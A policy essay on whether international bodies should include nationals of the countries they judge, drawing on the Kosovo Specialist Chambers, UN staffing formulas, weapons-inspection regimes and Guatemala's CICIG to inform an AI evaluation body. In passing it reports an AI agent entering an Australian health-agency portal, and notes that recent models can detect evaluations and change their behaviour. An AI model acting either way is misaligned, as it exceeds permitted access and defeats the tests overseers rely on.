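The 2017 survey covered 1,356 people, of whom 853 were ethnic Albanians and 402 ethnic Serbs. Among the Albanians, 76.4 per cent thought it unfair that the court would try only the crimes in Marty's report, which mainly concerned the KLA. Yet 60 per cent of them also thought the court likely to bring serious war criminals to justice. Serbs were divided on the fairness of the mandate, and 69 per cent thought the court unlikely to bring such people to justice.

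At least 36 per cent of the Albanians must have held both views. They may have distrusted the choice of defendants but trusted the judges, or they may have misunderstood whom the court would try. Among Albanians who considered themselves informed about the court, about half thought it would prosecute war criminals of any ethnicity, and a third expected it to try members of Yugoslav and Serbian state forces. For them, "justice" could have meant convicting Serbian officers.

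Only one question in Warren and colleagues' report mentions foreign judges: whether suspects could get a fair trial in a court outside Kosovo with international judges and prosecutors. Of the respondents, 67.4 per cent of Serbs and 42.2 per cent of Albanians said they could not. The question combined the court's location with the nationality of its judges and prosecutors, so it is impossible to tell which one respondents objected to. The results also include no comparable question about a court with Kosovar judges.

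Serbs were the more sceptical group, which is also odd if the question measured a dislike of foreign judges. They had little reason to prefer a Kosovar bench, which would probably have had an Albanian majority. Serbs in the discussion groups said that earlier courts, both local and international, had failed Serb victims, so their answers may reflect low expectations of any court.

PAX and a Kosovar organisation, Integra, commissioned a second survey in September 2020, just before the court made its first indictments public. It covered 1,065 people, including 815 Albanians and 150 Serbs. None of its 13 questions concerned the nationality of judges or staff. The table compares the two surveys. For both years, the figures on fairness exclude people who gave no answer.

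| Opinion of the court | Albanians, 2017 | Albanians, 2020 | Serbs, 2017 | Serbs, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mandate is unfair | 83.6% | 83.5% | 47.7% | 44.0% |
| It will bring justice | 60% | 39% | 29% | 7% |
| It will not bring justice | 31% | 54% | 69% | 56% |

Albanians' opinion of the mandate did not change. Their trust in the court appears to have fallen a lot, but some of the difference may come from the wording of the survey questions. In 2017 respondents said how likely the court was to bring war criminals to justice, and in 2020 they said how much they trusted it to bring justice for victims.

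Schenkel concludes that trust among Serbs rose slightly, because fewer of them expressed doubt. But the share who expected justice also fell, from 29 to 7 per cent, while 37 per cent did not know or did not answer. Many Serbs seem instead to have stopped having an opinion, though even that is uncertain because the second survey included only 150 Serbs.

If Albanians' trust did fall, neither the nationality rule nor the mandate can fully explain it, because both were the same in the two survey years. Schenkel points to the long wait for indictments and to nationalist politics after prosecutors summoned more than 100 former KLA fighters. Foreign judges might have irritated Albanians more as the cases approached, but neither survey could have detected this.

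The 2020 survey also asked for the main reason to consider the court bad for Kosovo. Among Albanians, 53.9 per cent chose "one-sided justice", 31.6 per cent said that not all perpetrators would face trial, 9.7 per cent called the court "just an international game", and 4.7 per cent feared that it would worsen relations between Serbs and Albanians. The list did not include foreign judges. Respondents could have named them under "other", but the published results show no answers there. This suggests that few considered foreign judges the main problem, though respondents tend to choose from the listed options.

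### What the critics want changed

Hehir held three workshops in Pristina, Kosovo's capital, in April 2018, one each for Albanians, Serbs and representatives of political parties. A participant in the Albanian or party workshop compared the creation of the court to the offer in *The Godfather* that nobody can refuse. Another saw little local ownership of the court and thought this was why people did not believe in it.

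Participants in the Albanian and party workshops all agreed that existing institutions should have handled the cases. They mentioned Kosovo's own courts, the UN mission's courts, the EU mission and the Yugoslavia tribunal. Foreigners had a large role in the UN mission's courts and the EU mission, and the tribunal had no Kosovar judges. The participants therefore seem to have objected to a new court that foreign governments had demanded specially for the KLA, rather than to foreign judges in principle.

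Hehir proposes more open proceedings, permanent offices in Kosovo and Serbia, and closer work with local groups that have documented crimes by both sides. He doesn't propose adding Kosovar judges. He thinks the best local partner is the Humanitarian Law Centre, a respected Kosovar-run organisation that could explain the war more convincingly than the court can. His proposals would give Kosovars a visible part in the process, but no access to confidential files and no vote on verdicts.

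The lawyer Andrea Trigoso calls for Kosovar judges and staff in *The Kosovo Specialist Chambers* (2020). She thinks they would understand the facts better and know better what would make the court legitimate in Kosovo. Local knowledge could well matter in these cases, since a KLA announcement about "collaborators" might mean something different to a person who had lived through the war. But her summary of why people reject the court lists international pressure, one-sided justice, the failures of earlier courts and the lack of support from Kosovo's politicians. Her proposal may still be right, but it doesn't follow from these reasons, since none of them concerns foreign staff.

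Trigoso also repeats a complaint from the 2017 discussion groups that Kosovo's Albanians could not apply for jobs at the court while Serbian citizens could. This was apparently wrong. Under the rule Doyle describes, neither group could apply unless they also held the passport of an eligible country, because Serbia is neither an EU member nor a contributing state. The complaint was the only clear objection to the staffing in the report on those groups, and it was partly a demand for equal treatment with Serbs. A body with a nationality rule should probably publicise who else the rule excludes.

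The strongest testimony for domestic judges in Hehir's article comes from Serbia. Milan Antonijević, who ran the Open Society Foundation there, told Hehir that Serbs generally accepted judgments against Serbian soldiers only from their own national courts. He attributed this to those courts' close links with the people. Even if he is right, the judges' nationality may be only a small part of the reason, because a national court also sits nearby, works in the local language and answers to no foreign sponsor.

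### The court's defence

Doyle defends the court mainly by pointing to its procedures. Kosovo and the EU agreed to hold the trials abroad to protect witnesses and prevent interference. Defendants can appeal to separate judges, and can then take complaints about their rights to the constitutional chamber. Anyone in Kosovo can watch the public hearings online in Albanian, Serbian or English. In Thaçi's trial, 61 witnesses testified without protective measures.

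Doyle answers the complaint that the court tries people from only one side of the war by saying that the EU and Kosovo's Assembly set its mandate, and that other courts have dealt with other crimes. That is true, but it will not satisfy someone whose family's killers no court has ever tried. Doyle also notes that the 16 victims in the court's first two war-crimes convictions were mostly Kosovo Albanians, the same ethnic group as the people convicted.

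A Kosovar judge might not have reassured all Kosovars. Some Albanians regard the KLA's leaders as liberators, while others lost relatives to them over support for a rival party. A judge from a KLA family might have pleased the first group and frightened the second. A Serb judge from Kosovo would have been just as Kosovar in law, but many Albanians would probably have seen the appointment as a further insult.

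The court's secrecy is harder to defend. Xhorxhina Bami, who covered the trials for the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, told Justice Info that most hearings were closed and that transcripts appeared weeks later, often heavily redacted. A court spokesperson, Angela Griep, replied that the amount of press coverage showed how much was public. Protecting witnesses requires some secrecy, but that secrecy means Kosovars have to trust foreign judges on evidence they cannot see. A Kosovar judge could at least have told the public that the hidden evidence was real, though many people might not have believed it.

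### The verdict on Thaçi

Thaçi resigned as president in November 2020, when the court made the charges against him public, and went to The Hague. His trial with three other former KLA leaders, Kadri Veseli, Rexhep Selimi and Jakup Krasniqi, opened in April 2023. The judges heard more than 130 witnesses.

On 16 September 2026 the judges convicted all four defendants of war crimes. According to the Kosovo Specialist Chambers' *Hashim Thaçi and co-defendants found guilty of war crimes* (2026), the judges found the men responsible for the murder of 96 people, the torture of 303 and the arbitrary detention of 385. Thaçi and Krasniqi each received 25 years in prison, Veseli 18 and Selimi 13. Prosecutors had asked for 45 years for each man.

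The judges acquitted the defendants of crimes against humanity because the prosecutor had not proved a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. They also acquitted them over several specific incidents. These acquittals are some evidence against the claim that the court existed simply to condemn the KLA. The presiding judge, Charles Smith, emphasised that the trial was not about the legitimacy of the KLA or its goal of independence. He added that Serbian forces had undoubtedly committed crimes against Kosovo Albanians, but that this trial did not deal with those crimes.

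The judges also described a persistent climate of witness intimidation. Some prosecution witnesses had withdrawn earlier statements, lied or recited lines they had learned.

Thousands of people rallied in Pristina the weekend before the verdict, carrying Albanian flags and a banner that asked the judges to declare the men innocent "in the name of the people". The judges had not yet given their reasons, so the rally shows loyalty to the defendants more than a response to the judgment. Armend Bekaj, a Kosovo-born researcher at Uppsala University, predicted in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Hague Verdict and Kosovo’s Unhealed Wounds* (2026) that most of the population would not see any guilty verdict as justice.

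Some veterans and politicians warned of unrest if the court convicted the men. There is some reason to doubt these warnings, because the arrests and transfers were calm when the court announced the charges against Thaçi in 2020, despite earlier signs that people might protest. In 2017, 51 per cent of Albanians told interviewers they would be ready to protest if the court charged KLA fighters, and Hehir reported that many people at his workshops expected unrest.

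Bereaved families explain most clearly what the court's opponents want. Sebahate Berisha lost all five of her children in a Serbian attack in April 1999. She told Justice Info that she had hoped to testify about their deaths, but no legal process had ever examined the attack. A court with the power to try the people who killed her children might have given her that chance, but a Kosovar judge in The Hague would not have.

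Kosovo's own courts have begun to fill part of this gap by holding a growing number of trials in absentia of Serbian soldiers and police commanders. Gëzim Visoka, a Kosovo-born professor in Dublin, regards these trials as partly a response to the court in The Hague. Kosovar judges therefore try war crimes, but in a separate system and with different defendants.

### Separating the three causes

People might reject the court because it has no Kosovar judges or staff, because it tries only one side's crimes, or because foreign governments pressed Kosovo to create it. All three have been true since the court began, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

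The evidence is strongest for the mandate. Of the three, it is the only one the surveys directly asked people to judge as fair or unfair, and in both years more than four in five Albanians with an opinion called it unfair. The Yugoslavia tribunal's popularity in Kosovo is further evidence, because that court had no Kosovar judges either but did prosecute Serbian leaders.

Outside pressure probably matters as well, but the surveys measured whether people believed there was pressure, not whether they resented it. In 2017, 77.6 per cent of Albanians agreed that pressure from Kosovo's allies was a reason for the court's creation. Since 60 per cent thought the court likely to bring justice, at least 37 per cent must have held both views. The discussion groups and Hehir's workshops show that some people resented the pressure. But only one Albanian in ten chose "an international game" as the main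 objection in 2020.

The data cannot isolate the effect of foreign staff, because the one relevant question combined foreign staffing with the court's location, and the foreign governments that demanded the court also designed its staffing rule. Foreign judges might matter mainly as a reminder of pressure from those governments. They might also make a one-sided mandate harder to accept, even if people would accept foreign judges in a court that tried both sides.

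Including a minority of Kosovar judges would therefore probably have changed public opinion less than widening the court's mandate. The same may apply to an AI oversight body. If it could investigate only American companies, many Americans would consider it unfair, and hiring American inspectors would do little to change their minds.

A survey experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers could describe the actual Specialist Chambers to a random half of respondents and a version with two Kosovar judges on each panel to the other half, then ask both groups whether they would accept a conviction. They could also vary the mandate by telling a random subset of each half that the court would try Serbian commanders too.

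## Nationality rules in inspection bodies and investigative commissions

The Kosovo court employs no Kosovars, but most international organisations try to hire from every country they serve and tell staff to ignore their own governments. The UN has done this since 1945. Inspection agencies hire in a similar way, but they also have rules about which employees may enter a particular country.

### The UN's staffing rules

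In *Chapter XV* of the UN Charter, Article 100 forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring, but the Secretary-General must also pay "due regard" to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. Putting merit before geography resembles Hobbs's view of courts, in which fair reflection is used only to choose between candidates who are already good enough.

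These duties also apply to officials seconded from governments. Under the staff regulations in the United Nations' *Appointment and promotion*, the Secretary-General appoints every staff member, including those on secondment. Seconded officials therefore answer to the UN while working there, but will still need a job at home afterwards.

The General Assembly has turned "due regard" into arithmetic. Each member state has a "desirable range" of posts, and the United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018) explains the calculation. Of the posts in the system, 40 per cent are shared equally among the 193 members, 55 per cent follow each state's contribution to the regular budget, and 5 per cent follow population. If B is the number of posts, c the country's share of the budget and p its share of the world's population, the middle of its range is:

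midpoint = (0.40 × B ÷ 193) + (0.55 × B × c) + (0.05 × B × p)

At the end of 2017, B was 3,600. A country that paid 2 per cent of the budget and had 1 per cent of the population would have had a midpoint of about 49 posts: 7.5 for membership, 39.6 for its budget contribution and 1.8 for its population. The range extends 15 per cent either side of the midpoint, so the UN would have considered anything from 42 to 56 nationals adequate. The margin is always at least 4.8 posts each way, which widens the range for small countries, and a tiny state needed only three nationals to be within its range.

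Population has very little weight in the formula. A country with a tenth of the world's people would have received 18 posts for its population, while a country paying a tenth of the budget would have received 198 for its contribution. Until 1962, budget contributions were the only factor. An AI body that copied this formula would give the largest shares of its posts to rich countries, including those where most of the developers are, and the number of people an AI system affected would hardly matter.

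The ranges guide recruitment but do not reserve a post for anyone. According to the United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), 17 member states had no nationals in the posts that count towards the ranges at the end of 2024, and 31 had too few. China was 258 people short of its minimum, Japan 122 and the United States 113. The American shortfall had grown from 26 a year earlier, mainly because the General Assembly added more than 1,300 posts to the system, which raised the ranges.

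The shortage of applicants is harder to fix than the formula. Between 2020 and 2024, the United Nations received an average of 175 applications for each of these vacancies, but only about one came from a state with no nationals in the system. It selected four such applicants in five years. The states without nationals included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. People with the right skills may have better offers at home, and an AI body would probably have the same difficulty hiring engineers.

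The UN exempts translators and interpreters from the system. It recruits them by competitive examination, open to every nationality, because it wants the best linguists it can get. The same exemption might suit people who test AI models, since an examination could also measure their skills.

Governments have more influence over senior UN appointments than the Charter suggests. Meron (1982) was already describing the erosion of the Secretary-General's independent power to appoint senior staff. According to Blue Smoke's *Ringfencing and the General Assembly* (2023), the Assembly has passed more than 15 resolutions since 1980 calling for an end to "ringfencing", the practice of keeping certain posts for certain countries, which suggests that the earlier resolutions did not work. Even if a founding charter reserves no posts for particular countries, some may therefore become reserved by custom,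 probably for the most powerful states.

### Inspectors and the states they visit

Inspectors see things that governments and companies want to hide, so states have demanded a say over which inspectors they admit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Brazil and Argentina have a joint agency, ABACC, which checks the nuclear material in both countries.

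| | IAEA | OPCW | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes inspectors | The Director General | The Technical Secretariat | The two governments, for a joint commission to approve |
| Who can refuse them | The inspected state, at any time | The inspected state, but not after it has received notice of an inspection | The commission, on which each country has two members |
| Who accompanies them | Officials of the inspected state, if it wishes | Escorts from the inspected state | Officials of the inspected state |
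| Can nationals inspect their own country? | The model agreement does not forbid it | Not in a challenge inspection | No, each country's inspectors visit the other |

### How states use the power to refuse

The IAEA's procedure strongly favours the inspected state. According to *The Agency's Inspectors*, the Director General must give the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and grade. The agency's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), then requires the state's consent. The state can withdraw its consent later, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the 35 states that run the agency between its annual conferences.

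Iran has used this power against whole groups of inspectors. It barred 38 in January 2007, the month after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on its nuclear programme. A statement of 22 January, reproduced by Iran Watch (2007), confirmed that the agency was discussing Iran's request to withdraw certain inspectors. It added that enough others remained to carry out the inspections.

The agency was more concerned in September 2023, when Iran withdrew its acceptance of several more inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, said they made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. They were reportedly French and German, and both countries' governments had been pressing Iran over its nuclear programme. The agency could appoint replacements, but they would need time to gain the same knowledge of Iran's enrichment plants.

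A state that can refuse inspectors by name can punish a foreign government and remove the inspectors who understand its sites best, all without formally ending inspections. A limit on the number of refusals would help, as would a rule that delays each refusal until a replacement has had time to learn the job.

The chemical weapons inspectors have somewhat better protection. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced by FAS, the secretariat sends every member state a list of inspectors with their nationalities, ranks and qualifications. Anyone whom a state does not refuse in writing within 30 days counts as accepted. A state may object to an inspector later, but the objection takes 30 days to take effect. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team.

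Rules about a team's composition cannot stop a government from refusing a visa. In 2021 Syria refused to admit the lead technical expert of the OPCW team checking its chemical weapons declaration. The OPCW would not send the team without all its members, and the talks in Damascus stalled for more than a year. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new authorities invited the inspectors back.

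### The ban on nationals in challenge inspections

Most chemical weapons inspections are routine visits to sites that a state has declared. The annex's general rules do not bar inspectors from such visits in their own country, though the state can refuse them as it can any other inspector. Part X of the annex sets a stricter rule for challenge inspections, which one member state can demand when it suspects another of breaking the convention. No national of either state may be on the team. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, has the same rule for its on-site inspections.

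The convention thus excludes nationals of both the accusing and the accused state. If a comparable AI treaty had existed in 2026 and Australia had demanded an inspection of OpenAI, neither Australians nor Americans could have served on the team. Excluding both is fairer than excluding only one, but the team would lose a good deal of expertise.

In return, the accusing state may ask to send an observer, who can be one of its own nationals. The inspected state can refuse, but the inspectors must record the refusal in their final report. The observer can tell the accusing state whether the inspectors did a proper job, but has no part in the findings. An Australian might have suited this role in the Medicare breach.

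No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these rules would work in one. Governments may have held back because they expected the accused state to accuse them in return, or because they feared that an inspection would find nothing.

### American inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Many of its experts were on loan from governments, which continued to pay them. In October 1997 Iraq ordered the Americans among them to leave, and expelled them two weeks later. The UN withdrew most of the other inspectors rather than let Iraq choose the team by nationality. All the inspectors returned within about a week, after Russia negotiated with Iraq.

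The commission was probably right to refuse to continue without the Americans, because other countries could otherwise have made the same demand. But Iraq's suspicion was plausible. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that United States intelligence had used the commission's work to spy on Iraq's government.

Later that year, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors as UN staff, bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter, instead of borrowing them from governments. Americans could still apply. Changing who employed the inspectors was a better remedy than restricting their nationality, since an inspector borrowed from Norway could have passed information to an intelligence agency just as one borrowed from the United States could.

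### Cross-inspection by Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina both developed uranium enrichment outside international control, and for years each worried that the other might build a bomb. In 1991 they promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify that they did. Inspectors from each country check the other's sites.

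ABACC's inspectors are mostly specialists from Argentina's and Brazil's nuclear organisations. Each government proposes candidates, and a four-member commission draws up the list of inspectors. Each country appoints two of the commission's members, so neither can outvote the other. ABACC's secretariat calls on inspectors from the list for particular missions, and they answer to the secretariat while on a mission. An Argentine and a Brazilian take turns heading the secretariat.

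Brazil and Argentina's arrangement is nearly the opposite of a challenge inspection, in which the convention keeps the suspicious state off the team. They inspect each other, so the inspectors come from the neighbour with most reason to be suspicious. An Argentine engineer who has run an enrichment plant knows what to look for in a Brazilian one and has a national interest in finding it. Home bias is considered a defect in the studies of judges, but it helps here because it makes the inspector more careful.

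The two countries could agree to go easy on each other, but the IAEA provides a check. Under a four-party agreement that took effect in 1994, its inspectors also verify the material in both countries and must reach their own conclusions.

Neither Brazil nor Argentina seems to have publicly expelled the other's inspectors. In the best-known dispute, in 2004, Brazil refused to let the IAEA see the centrifuges at its new Resende enrichment plant and hid them behind panels to protect their design. Late that year the two sides settled on partial access that left the centrifuges covered. Although ABACC already used Argentine inspectors in Brazil, the IAEA still needed to see for itself, and Brazil was no less protective of its technology.

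Cross-inspection also requires both countries to have something to inspect. The United States and China could in principle inspect each other's AI laboratories, though their security services might object. Australia has no comparable laboratories, so it could not bargain for access on the same terms.

### Guatemala's commission against impunity

The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG in Spanish) investigated criminal networks inside the Guatemalan state from 2007 to 2019. Many of these networks had grown out of the military and intelligence services of the civil war, which ended in 1996. Their members could bribe or threaten the officials who were supposed to prosecute them.

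A 2004 plan would have let an international commission prosecute cases itself. Guatemala's Constitutional Court objected that the constitution gave this power to national prosecutors. Guatemala's December 2006 agreement with the UN therefore gave CICIG a smaller role. It could investigate, propose reforms and join a criminal case as a complementary prosecutor, but the Guatemalan public prosecutor's office remained in charge of the case and Guatemalan judges decided it.

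The Secretary-General appointed the head of the commission in Guatemala, and foreign donors paid for the commission's work. The three commissioners came from Spain, Costa Rica and Colombia, so each spoke the language and knew a related legal system. Hobbs recommends something similar for foreign judges. The commission's staff included Guatemalans as well as foreign investigators and lawyers.

Most of the important cases went through a special unit in the public prosecutor's office. Its Guatemalan prosecutors, who had the legal power to act, worked with the commission's investigators on wiretaps, bank records and witness statements, and then took the evidence to court. The commission's foreign staff brought experience of organised crime and were harder to intimidate than their Guatemalan colleagues.

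Because of this division of work, the commission depended heavily on whoever was attorney general. In June 2010 the first commissioner, Carlos Castresana, resigned and accused the new attorney general, Conrado Reyes, of links to organised crime. The Constitutional Court annulled Reyes's appointment days later. His successors, Claudia Paz y Paz and then Thelma Aldana, worked closely with the commission, which achieved its best results during their terms.

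In April 2015 the commission and the prosecutors accused a network of customs officials of taking bribes to reduce import duties. They traced the scheme to the vice-president, Roxana Baldetti, and the president, Otto Pérez Molina. Baldetti resigned in May after large street protests, and Pérez Molina resigned in September. A Guatemalan court convicted both in December 2022, more than three years after the commission closed.

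The commission had no vote on verdicts, but by its own account it helped to expose about 70 criminal networks and convict some 400 people. That is far more than any of the mixed courts achieved, though customs fraud is usually easier to prove than crimes against humanity.

Polls in the last years of the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) put public support at around 70 per cent, well above that of most Guatemalan institutions. Guatemalans evidently trusted it despite its foreign leadership. But CICIG was also sending unpopular politicians to prison with the help of Guatemalan prosecutors whom people saw on television, and it is unclear from the polls how much of the support came from the mixture of nationalities and how much from the arrests.

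### How the government ended the commission

The commission ended despite having 70 per cent support. In August 2017 the third commissioner, Iván Velásquez of Colombia, and Aldana asked to have President Jimmy Morales's immunity lifted so that they could investigate his election campaign's financing. Two days later Morales declared Velásquez unwelcome and ordered him to leave, but the Constitutional Court blocked the order.

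On 31 August 2018 Morales announced that he would not renew the commission's mandate. A few days later he used his control over the border to bar Velásquez, who was abroad, from returning. In December the government withdrew the visas of several investigators. In January 2019 it tried to cancel the whole agreement, but the Constitutional Court stopped that too. The mandate ran out on 3 September 2019.

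Morales said that the commission had exceeded its mandate and violated Guatemala's sovereignty. Part of this criticism was reasonable, since some defendants spent years in detention before trial and Guatemalan voters could not remove the commissioner. But his complaints about sovereignty are less convincing because he made them only after the commission, which he had supported, investigated him. His brother and son were also facing fraud charges in another of its cases, though a court acquitted both in August 2019.

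The Guatemalan prosecutors were in more danger than their foreign colleagues after the commission left. In July 2021 Consuelo Porras, who succeeded Aldana as attorney general in 2018, dismissed Juan Francisco Sandoval, the head of the special unit. He fled the country within hours. Dozens of other prosecutors and judges went into exile, and the authorities jailed some who stayed.

The Guatemalan case complicates the lesson from Cambodia, where local officials depended on the government for their careers and mostly voted as it wished. The Guatemalan prosecutors also depended on their state, but they pursued its president. Domestic staff can be independent, but a body that relies on their independence should plan for what happens to them when it leaves.

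### The inspected state's seat and staff

When an inspection team excludes a state's nationals, the state keeps its place in the organisation that sends the team. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state can ask the Board of Governors to consider any dispute over how the agreement applies, and the Board must invite it to take part in the discussion. A state on the Board also keeps its vote, but one biased vote does little harm among 35 members. In March 2022, Russia voted against a Board resolution calling on it to stop its actions at Ukraine's nuclear sites, and the resolution passed by 26 votes to 2.

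The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about one decision, whether to stop a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, and doing so requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state to be inspected may take part in the vote. Both keep their rights on all other matters, such as the budget.

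The states that govern an organisation can still threaten the independence of its staff. In April 2002 the OPCW's member states dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, a Brazilian, at the request of the United States. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the post. OPCW inspectors might reasonably have wondered how well they were protected themselves.

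The inspected state's officials also do much of the practical work. In nuclear inspections, the state keeps accounts of its own nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them with independent measurements. The agency must use the state's system as fully as it can and avoid duplicating it. When chemical weapons inspectors visit India, the law requires an Indian officer to accompany them, observe everything they do and clear up ambiguities, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

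These officials can provide much of the local knowledge expected from domestic staff. An officer from Services Australia could have explained the Medicare portal's logs to a foreign team without helping to write its conclusions. But an escort works for the government under inspection and has some reason to give the explanation that suits it best. The inspectors therefore need enough expertise to notice wrong answers and enough access to check them against the original records.

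## How evaluating AI differs from trying crimes

Much of the evidence about domestic members comes from courts, whose work is rather different from what an AI body would do. A war-crimes judge decides whether someone goes to prison for acts committed years ago, while an AI evaluator measures what a system can do and may have to measure it again after the next update. Some arguments about domestic judges apply equally well to evaluators, but others are weaker or even support the opposite conclusion.

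### Whose conduct is in question

War-crimes courts usually try people from the society that suffered. The leaders of the Kosovo Liberation Army came from Kosovo and so did most of their victims, so a Kosovar judge might have had ties to either group. This is a large part of why the courts' founders distrust domestic judges. In AI cases, the affected country and the developer's country are often different. An Australian evaluator probably has no ties to OpenAI, so the case for giving places to domestic evaluators is stronger than the case for domestic judges in a war-crimes court.

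An Australian could still be biased, but more likely towards harshness, because Australia was the victim. An Australian would have the more familiar bias, towards protecting their own country, when judging why the Medicare portal was so easy to enter.

In AI evaluation, the closest counterpart to the distrusted domestic judge is often a national of the developer's country. Markovic (2014), in *International Criminal Trials and the Disqualification of Judges*, describes how Germany's Supreme Court in Leipzig tried twelve German citizens for crimes committed in the First World War. It convicted six and sentenced them to between six months and four years. The Allies remembered this after the Second World War and did not leave the main trials to German courts. If an AI body let only Americans assess American models, people elsewhere might suspect similar leniency, even if the Americans did the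 job well.

Markovic also argues that international criminal courts may disregard domestic values because they act where national justice has proved inadequate. The ICC, for example, can take a case only if the national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it. This reason for excluding domestic members is much weaker in AI evaluation. Australia had no right to see OpenAI's training runs, so not investigating them was not a failure on its part.

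### A verdict and a test result

A verdict decides a person's guilt and can lead to decades in prison, and a court can't easily repeat a trial because someone doubts a judge. In August 2013 the Yugoslavia tribunal removed the Danish judge Frederik Harhoff from the trial of Vojislav Šešelj, a Serbian nationalist politician. Harhoff had written a letter suggesting he favoured convictions. According to Detektor's *Hague Disqualifies 'Biased' Judge From Seselj Trial* (2013), the judges had already heard all the evidence and planned to deliver a verdict that October. A new judge had to catch up, and the verdict did not come until March 2016.

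Other people can check a test result much more quickly than a verdict. If an Australian reports that a model can break into a certain kind of server, a Brazilian with access to the same model can run the test again. This makes a biased tester less dangerous than a biased judge, which weakens the case for keeping domestic testers out. It also weakens the case for guaranteeing them places, because others can get the result without them.

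Outsiders can sometimes check a system even if its maker keeps the method secret. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court could not verify the program's secret method, but let judges keep using it as long as it came with written warnings and they did not base a sentence on it alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who compared the program's predictions with those of untrained volunteers and found the program's only slightly better. Dressel and Farid needed data and statistical skill to do this, but they did not need to belong to an official body.

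Repeating a test doesn't catch every error. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, so teams from ten countries could all get the same misleading result. Repetition also can't reveal problems that no one has tested for, such as how an agent might misbehave on a health agency's statistics portal. Someone who has worked with such portals might think to test this, which is an argument for domestic testers that doesn't depend on their impartiality.

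Investigating an incident is more like holding a trial. The Medicare breach happened once, and OpenAI holds most of the records of what its agent did. An investigator would have to decide which accounts to believe and what to infer from missing evidence. Lessons from courts about bias therefore apply more to incident investigators than to people who run standard tests.

Even an advisory finding can have serious consequences. When Bosnia sued Serbia for genocide at the ICJ, the judges relied almost entirely on the Yugoslavia tribunal's findings about the conflict, according to Markovic. A regulator could similarly use an evaluation body's report to justify a fine or a ban, and the developer would have good reason to ask who wrote it.

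An evaluator could score a model's answers without knowing which company or country produced them, a safeguard against national bias that judges lack because they can't avoid knowing who the defendant is. Markovic describes a study in which psychologists showed Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs real peace proposals from 1993, but told half of the participants the wrong author. The supposed author affected people's opinions more than the contents did. Israeli Jews even reacted more negatively to an Israeli proposal labelled Palestinian than to a Palestinian one labelled Israeli. Hiding the source would not work in every test, since a model may reveal its maker, but where it does work, the evaluator's nationality should matter much less.

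### Past acts and changing systems

A war-crimes court tries acts committed in a limited period, usually in one country. The Kosovo court, for example, covers three years. Those acts don't change during the trial, though witnesses may forget them, so a judge's detailed knowledge of that place and time stays useful until the trial ends.

A developer can change an AI system after evaluators have finished testing it. Medical regulators already have this problem. According to Rost, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use machine learning by early 2025, most of them built for narrow tasks. Under the agency's procedure for devices that change after approval, the manufacturer sets out the planned changes in advance. The maker of a general-purpose model would find it much harder to list everything a future version might do.

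The affected country's computer systems change too. An Australian who worked on Medicare's databases in 2020 might know little about the portal that OpenAI's agent entered in 2026. This pace of change is a reason to keep in regular contact with people who run public services now, rather than give one expert a long-term seat because of what they used to know.

### More affected countries than seats

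A mixed court can reserve seats for domestic judges because it usually deals with one country, but an AI system available online may affect nearly every country. If the 40 seats on the UN's AI panel rotated equally among all 193 member states in three-year terms, a full rotation would take about 14 and a half years. Each country would go more than 11 years without a seat, and developers would probably replace their models many times in that period.

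Reserving the seats for the most affected countries would not solve the problem because, as the Medicare breach showed, nobody knows in advance which countries those will be. This is probably the biggest weakness in using mixed courts as a model for permanent seats, but it matters less for a temporary place given to someone from the affected country after an incident comes to light.

### Threats to people and leaks of secrets

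An Australian who tests an American model is much less likely to face threats than a witness or domestic judge in Kosovo, so one of the strongest reasons for excluding domestic judges mostly does not apply to AI evaluation.

The main danger in evaluating AI is that an evaluator leaks secrets or lets a commercial or national interest influence the findings. An evaluator might learn about an unreleased model or an unfixed security flaw, and might hope for a job with one of the developer's competitors. Being from the affected country doesn't necessarily make these problems worse. Australia has no company comparable to OpenAI, so an Australian evaluator has less of a national motive to damage OpenAI than an evaluator from a country with a direct rival.

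Governments may still want the information for their intelligence services, as the history of UNSCOM suggests. This weakens the case for letting domestic staff, or anyone on loan from a government, access the most sensitive material.

But the affected country may have a legitimate need to know a secret. Kosovo's government had no good reason to learn a protected witness's name, whereas Services Australia urgently needed to know how OpenAI's agent had entered its server. A rule that kept every Australian away from the evidence could have delayed the repair.

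### Courts have no single rule on nationality

Founders of an AI body cannot simply copy the courts' rule on nationality, because different courts have chosen nearly opposite rules.

| Body | What happens to a member from a country involved in the case |
|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Keeps their seat, and a party without a national on the bench may add a judge |
| European Court of Human Rights | Sits in the case, but cannot decide it alone |
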